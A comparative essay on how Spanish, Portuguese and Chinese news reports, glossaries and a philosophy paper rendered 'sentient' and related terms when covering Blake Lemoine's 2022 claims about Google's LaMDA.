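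La Voz makes this worse in an earlier passage, which reports that Google can recalibrate LaMDA to improve the "sensibilidad" (sensitivity) of its responses. Google's English word was "sensibleness", its term for whether a reply makes sense in the conversation. As a result, Google seems first to offer to make LaMDA more sensitive and then to deny that it is sensitive at all. BBC Mundo correctly explains the requirement as "tener sentido" (to make sense).

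### "Sintiente" in a philosophy journal

None of these news reports uses "sintiente", but Carlos Eduardo Maldonado, a philosopher at the Universidad El Bosque in Bogotá, uses it repeatedly in *LaMDA no piensa, siente* ("LaMDA does not think, it feels") (2022). The paper calls LaMDA a "persona sintiente", which the English abstract gives as "sentient person". It also uses "sintiente" when describing Lemoine's claim, once adding the English word in brackets.

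The Spanish philosopher Xavier Zubiri had already used the variant "sentiente" in the title of *Inteligencia sentiente* ("Sentient Intelligence"). *“Inteligencia sentiente” de X. Zubiri* (Marquínez Argote, 2013) examines the book's vocabulary from a linguistic point of view. Academic readers were therefore more likely than newspaper readers to have seen the word before.

Maldonado separates feeling from thinking more clearly than the journalists did. Maldonado argues that a system could feel without necessarily being able to think, and that the question of consciousness can stay "entre paréntesis" (in brackets). Living things sensed their surroundings long before any of them reasoned, and bacteria still act on what they sense. But Maldonado also maintains that sensations and feelings are already cognitive acts, so the title's "no piensa" (does not think) is hard to take literally. The abstract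 uses the weaker phrase "no (simplemente) piensa" (does not simply think).

The argument that LaMDA actually feels is that we know from people's gestures, actions and words whether they love or hate us, so Lemoine was entitled to conclude from months of conversation that LaMDA felt something. The objection from Triebler's experts, that text generators only predict likely words, applies to this argument. Maldonado wrongly denies that LaMDA was a large language model, and so leaves out the main reason for doubting its words.

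The word "persona" adds a claim of personhood that "sintiente" does not imply. Maldonado also lists "sensibilidad" among six ways in which LaMDA's language surpasses the average person's. As in La Voz, the word appears to be a translation of "sensibleness", Google's measure of coherent conversation. In an article about whether a machine can feel, readers could easily mistake it for a measure of feeling.

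Portuguese has a close relative of the word, "senciente", and a Brazilian journalist did use it. Cordeiro, in *Afinal, a inteligência artificial do Google se tornou senciente?*, an article for the São Paulo college Insper, asks whether Google's AI has become "senciente" and quotes Google as finding no evidence that LaMDA was "senciente". The claim and the denial therefore use the same word, as they did in English. But Cordeiro explains the word by asking whether LaMDA is aware of its own existence and can reflect or make moral judgements about its decisions, which is self-awareness and moral agency. Cordeiro later says that dogs feel pain and happiness, but that it is hard to say whether they know they exist. Cordeiro's explanation therefore leaves open whether a dog is "senciente", although a dog that feels pain is sentient in the philosophers' sense.

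## Chinese reports: "意识", "自我意识" and "感知力"

The technology site Engadget reported Lemoine's dismissal in English and Chinese. In the English report, Lemoine claims that LaMDA had "gained sentience". In the Chinese one, he claims that it had 自我意识, or self-awareness, and Google replies that AI cannot possibly have it, which Google had not said in English.

### What the Chinese words cover

Mainland publications use simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones, so 意识 and 意識 are the same word.

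| Term | Pinyin | Literal gloss | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 意识 | yìshí | mind + know | consciousness, awareness |
| 自我意识 | zìwǒ yìshí | self + consciousness | self-awareness |
| 自主意识 | zìzhǔ yìshí | self-governing + consciousness | autonomous consciousness, a mind of one's own |
| 感知力 | gǎnzhīlì | sense + know + power | the capacity to sense or perceive |
| 知觉 | zhījué | know + feel | perception, or the feeling that a numb hand lacks |

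意识 is about as broad as "consciousness" in English. It covers both the consciousness a patient can lose and a driver's awareness of danger ("safety 意识"). 自我意识 is clearer than the German "Selbstbewusstsein", which can also mean confidence, because Chinese has a separate everyday word for that, 自信. 自主意识 emphasises independence and suggests a machine that makes its own decisions, which it could in principle do without feeling anything.

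Of the five terms, 感知力 is closest in meaning to the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, but the match is inexact. Chinese engineers also use 感知 for machine perception, such as when a driverless car detects pedestrians. A reader could therefore accept that a machine has 感知力 without believing that it can suffer.

Two glossaries for Chinese learners of English translate "sentient" with words for sensing. *Google Fires Engineer who Claimed AI chatbot LaMDA is 'Sentient'*, from the online English school tutorABC, gives 有感知力的 (having the capacity to perceive) and 能有感覺的 (able to have sensations). The second better describes a being that can feel pain. The other glossary accompanies a bilingual text of Grant and Metz's New York Times report, *Google Sidelines Engineer Who Claims Its A.I. Is Sentient*, and gives 有知觉力的 with the English definition "be able to perceive or feel".

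Neither glossary gives "self-aware" as a meaning of "sentient", and tutorABC lists "self-aware" as a separate word. Neither is a strong authority, but the differences between their translations suggest that Chinese had no single settled word for "sentient" outside specialist writing, though journalists could choose from several words for sensing.

### Engadget's two editions

The Chinese report follows the English one closely enough for a comparison, although it condenses and rearranges the text:

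| English edition | Chinese edition | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "gained sentience" | 已經具備了自我意識 | already had self-awareness |
| "in no way sentient" | 不可能擁有自我意識 | cannot possibly have self-awareness |
| "don't develop intent" | 並沒有建立自我意識 | has not developed self-awareness |

The English Engadget report also says Lemoine wondered whether LaMDA had a soul and told Wired he believed it was a person. The Chinese Engadget report omits both and says instead that his claim reminded people of Skynet (天網), the computer system in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. Like Triebler's mention of HAL 9000, the comparison suggests danger rather than suffering.

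If the Chinese writer worked from the English edition, "sentience" became self-awareness in translation. But the Chinese sentence is about what Lemoine told the Washington Post, and he did talk about self-awareness there. He and LaMDA had been discussing a rule from Isaac Asimov's fiction, under which robots must protect themselves unless that would harm a human or break an order. Lemoine thought the rule made robots sound like slaves. LaMDA asked how a butler differed from a slave, and he answered that a butler gets paid. LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI.

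Lemoine said that this "level of self-awareness about what its own needs were" had attracted his interest. The exchange appears in the English text that a Sina blogger posted below a Chinese article, *谷歌一工程师公布“震惊世界”的发现却惨遭停职* (2022). So 自我意識 is a poor translation of "sentience" but a fair description of what first impressed Lemoine.

English-speaking journalists had also connected sentience with self-awareness. Engadget's *Google places an engineer on leave after claiming its AI is sentient*, published in June, says it is easy to see why Lemoine thought LaMDA had achieved sentience, because it seems able "to think about its own existence". In July Reuters described his claim as being about "a self-aware person". A Chinese writer who had read either report could reasonably have concluded that "sentient" meant self-aware.

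The translation in the third row of the table is harder to defend. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team, argued that systems like LaMDA have no intentions of their own and only model how people express theirs in text. The Chinese translates her "intent" as self-awareness, and the "communicative intent" that people express as their opinions (意见). But intent does not require self-awareness, since a hen can intend to reach some grain without having any concept of itself. The translation makes Mitchell appear to answer Lemoine's claim directly, when she was making a different point about language.

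The Chinese report prints Google's July statement in English, including its reference to claims "that LaMDA is sentient". The Chinese summary above it says only that Google investigated the claims and found nothing. As in Business Punk, only readers with good English could tell that Google was denying sentience.

### From "no evidence" to "impossible"

Google's first denial was only about LaMDA and the evidence on whether it was sentient. In July, Engadget's English summary said that Google's AI was "in no way sentient". This is firmer but still fair, because Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, had also called existing conversational models "not sentient".

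The Chinese edition goes further in two ways. 不可能 means "impossible", so the denial is about what could ever happen, and its subject is "AI", where the English has Google's own AI. Most readers would probably take it as a statement about AI in general, since nothing in the sentence limits it to LaMDA, although Chinese has no articles and "AI" could also mean "the AI", LaMDA.

Finding no evidence of sentience in LaMDA would leave open that Google might find some later or build a sentient successor, whereas saying that AI cannot be self-aware at all would rule out both. Gabriel had not ruled out sentient AI in the long term. Engadget's June report also ended with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had said in 2019 that no existing computer was conscious, or even close, but that a conscious robot was possible in principle.

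The change from "no evidence" to "impossible" therefore arose in the Chinese report. The writer may not have intended a philosophical claim. 不可能 can simply be emphatic, like "no way" in English, and may have been an attempt to translate "in no way".

*專家判斷 Google LaMDA AI 已有自我意識並非事實,但 AI 能說服專業工程師「自己是人」仍有一定意義?*, a report on the Taiwanese site KOC, also uses 自我意識 for Lemoine's claim, but it limits Google's denial to LaMDA. In its paraphrase, Google says that the signs so far do not prove that this language model has self-awareness. The report adds that many experts expect self-aware AI before long, which is the opposite of what Engadget's Chinese report attributed to Google.

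KOC treats self-awareness mainly as a technical milestone. The report begins with the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ends with a warning about what could happen if people mistook a flawed system for AGI. It comes closer to "sentience" once, when it says an engineer like Lemoine should be able to tell whether an AI has 自我意識 or 類人類知覺 (human-like perception).

KOC also translates LaMDA's statement that it is a person as 我是人, with the English in brackets. 人 means both "person" and "human being", so without the English, LaMDA could seem to be making the obviously false claim that it is human.

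### The New York Times in Chinese

In the bilingual text of the New York Times report, by contrast, the shift is already in the English, and the Chinese translation is faithful to it. The text is chapter 45 of 小橘子的英语笔记 (Little Orange's English Notes), a set of study notes on a Chinese reading app. The notes don't list a translator, so the Chinese could come from the Times or the compiler.

Grant and Metz wrote that Lemoine believed LaMDA "had consciousness and a soul", which is translated exactly as 有意识,有灵魂. Google's statement that its systems "did not have consciousness" is translated just as closely, as 并不具有意识. In both sentences, the American reporters had already shifted from "sentient" to "consciousness".

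The translation of "sentient" itself is less consistent. In the first sentence, Google dismisses a claim that its AI has 感知能力 (the ability to perceive), a term closely related to 感知力. In the headline, the engineer says that the program is "有意识" (conscious). The English headline has only "sentient", so this change did arise in translation, perhaps because the translator took the word from later in the article. The chapter title, 有意识有灵魂的AI (AI with consciousness and a soul), also omits the attribution to Lemoine.

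Some of the confusion in the Chinese text comes from the original. In both, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, says that such systems are not powerful enough to attain "true intelligence", translated exactly as 真正的智能. His remark is about competence, so it does not answer whether LaMDA could feel.

### "Autonomous emotions" in the Global Times

In the mainland newspaper Global Times (环球时报), *谷歌一工程师公布“震惊世界”的发现,却惨遭停职* (2022) reports that LaMDA had shown 自主情感 (zìzhǔ qínggǎn), or "autonomous emotions". 自主 suggests that the emotions were LaMDA's own and not produced on command. The BBC had similarly written in English that the system might have "its own feelings", but the Global Times credits the Guardian and the Washington Post, not the BBC.

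情感 is closer than 自我意识 to the philosophers' sense of "sentient", because emotions usually feel good or bad. But like Spanish "sentimientos", it would not normally include the pain of a broken leg. LaMDA made a similar distinction in Lemoine's interview, describing feelings as "raw data", together with likes and dislikes, and emotions as reactions to them. 情感 fits only what LaMDA called emotions, but the Global Times also reports that LaMDA seemed to have its own 喜好 (likes).

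The newspaper gives Google's denial in full. It reports Google as saying that there was no evidence that LaMDA had autonomous emotions and much evidence that it did not. Lemoine's claim and Google's denial use the same term, as in English, so readers could see that Google was answering him.

The choice of 情感 may have influenced other parts of the report. Lemoine told the Washington Post that if he had not known what LaMDA was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics". The Global Times instead reports that LaMDA showed the autonomous emotions of a child that age. DW's English article had already credited LaMDA with a child's ability to think and feel, but the Chinese report does not mention thinking.

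A later change is more misleading. The Washington Post wrote that Lemoine had spoken to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's "unethical activities". The Global Times says he told a member of Congress about Google's "不人道" (inhumane) behaviour. Because this follows several paragraphs about a program that has emotions and is afraid of being switched off, readers could easily conclude that he was reporting cruelty to LaMDA. The Post did not report this, and according to Grant and Metz, the documents he gave to a senator's office were about religious discrimination.

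In the Washington Post, the experts object that a system can produce replies from what people have written online without understanding the meaning. The Global Times adds that we therefore cannot say AI has autonomous emotions. But a being can feel fear without understanding language, so the experts' point does not prove that LaMDA had no emotions.

### "自主意识", "感知力" and regional usage

A user of Alibaba Cloud's developer site in mainland China posted Lemoine's internal document in English under a Chinese title that describes it as a report on LaMDA's 自主意识 ("autonomous consciousness"). The English title directly below is "Is LaMDA Sentient?". The user comments that one report cannot show much and that only rigorous experiments could settle whether AI has autonomous consciousness.

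Lemoine's introduction bases the case for sentience on feelings, emotions and subjective experiences, not on independence (自主). LaMDA's later objection to being used, "I don't want to be an expendable tool", gives some support for 自主, but it is mainly a demand to be treated as a person. The Chinese title is a description, not a strict translation, so it is weaker evidence of a mistranslation than the Spanish "¿Tiene LaMDA sentimientos?".

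The Chinese title of tutorABC's English lesson on the dismissal uses 有感知力. The lesson then translates "is sentient" as 具有感知能力 and "self-aware" as 自我意識, separating two properties that Engadget's Chinese edition merged. It has the most careful translation of "sentient" among these texts, but it omits Lemoine's strongest claim, that LaMDA was a person. Where the English says he believed LaMDA was "a self-aware person", the Chinese says that it had self-awareness and its own thoughts.

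The lesson is not a news report, and none of the 2022 Chinese news reports discussed here uses 有感知力. Engadget and KOC wrote 自我意識, and the Global Times wrote 自主情感. These reports are too few to show that Chinese news never used 有感知力.

They are also too few to establish a regional pattern. The texts in traditional characters mostly use 自我意識, while two of the mainland texts use compounds with 自主. But traditional characters do not show whether a writer was in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and readers could follow the story in both scripts. KOC, for example, recommended an article in simplified characters to its Taiwanese readers because the article translated the interview line by line.
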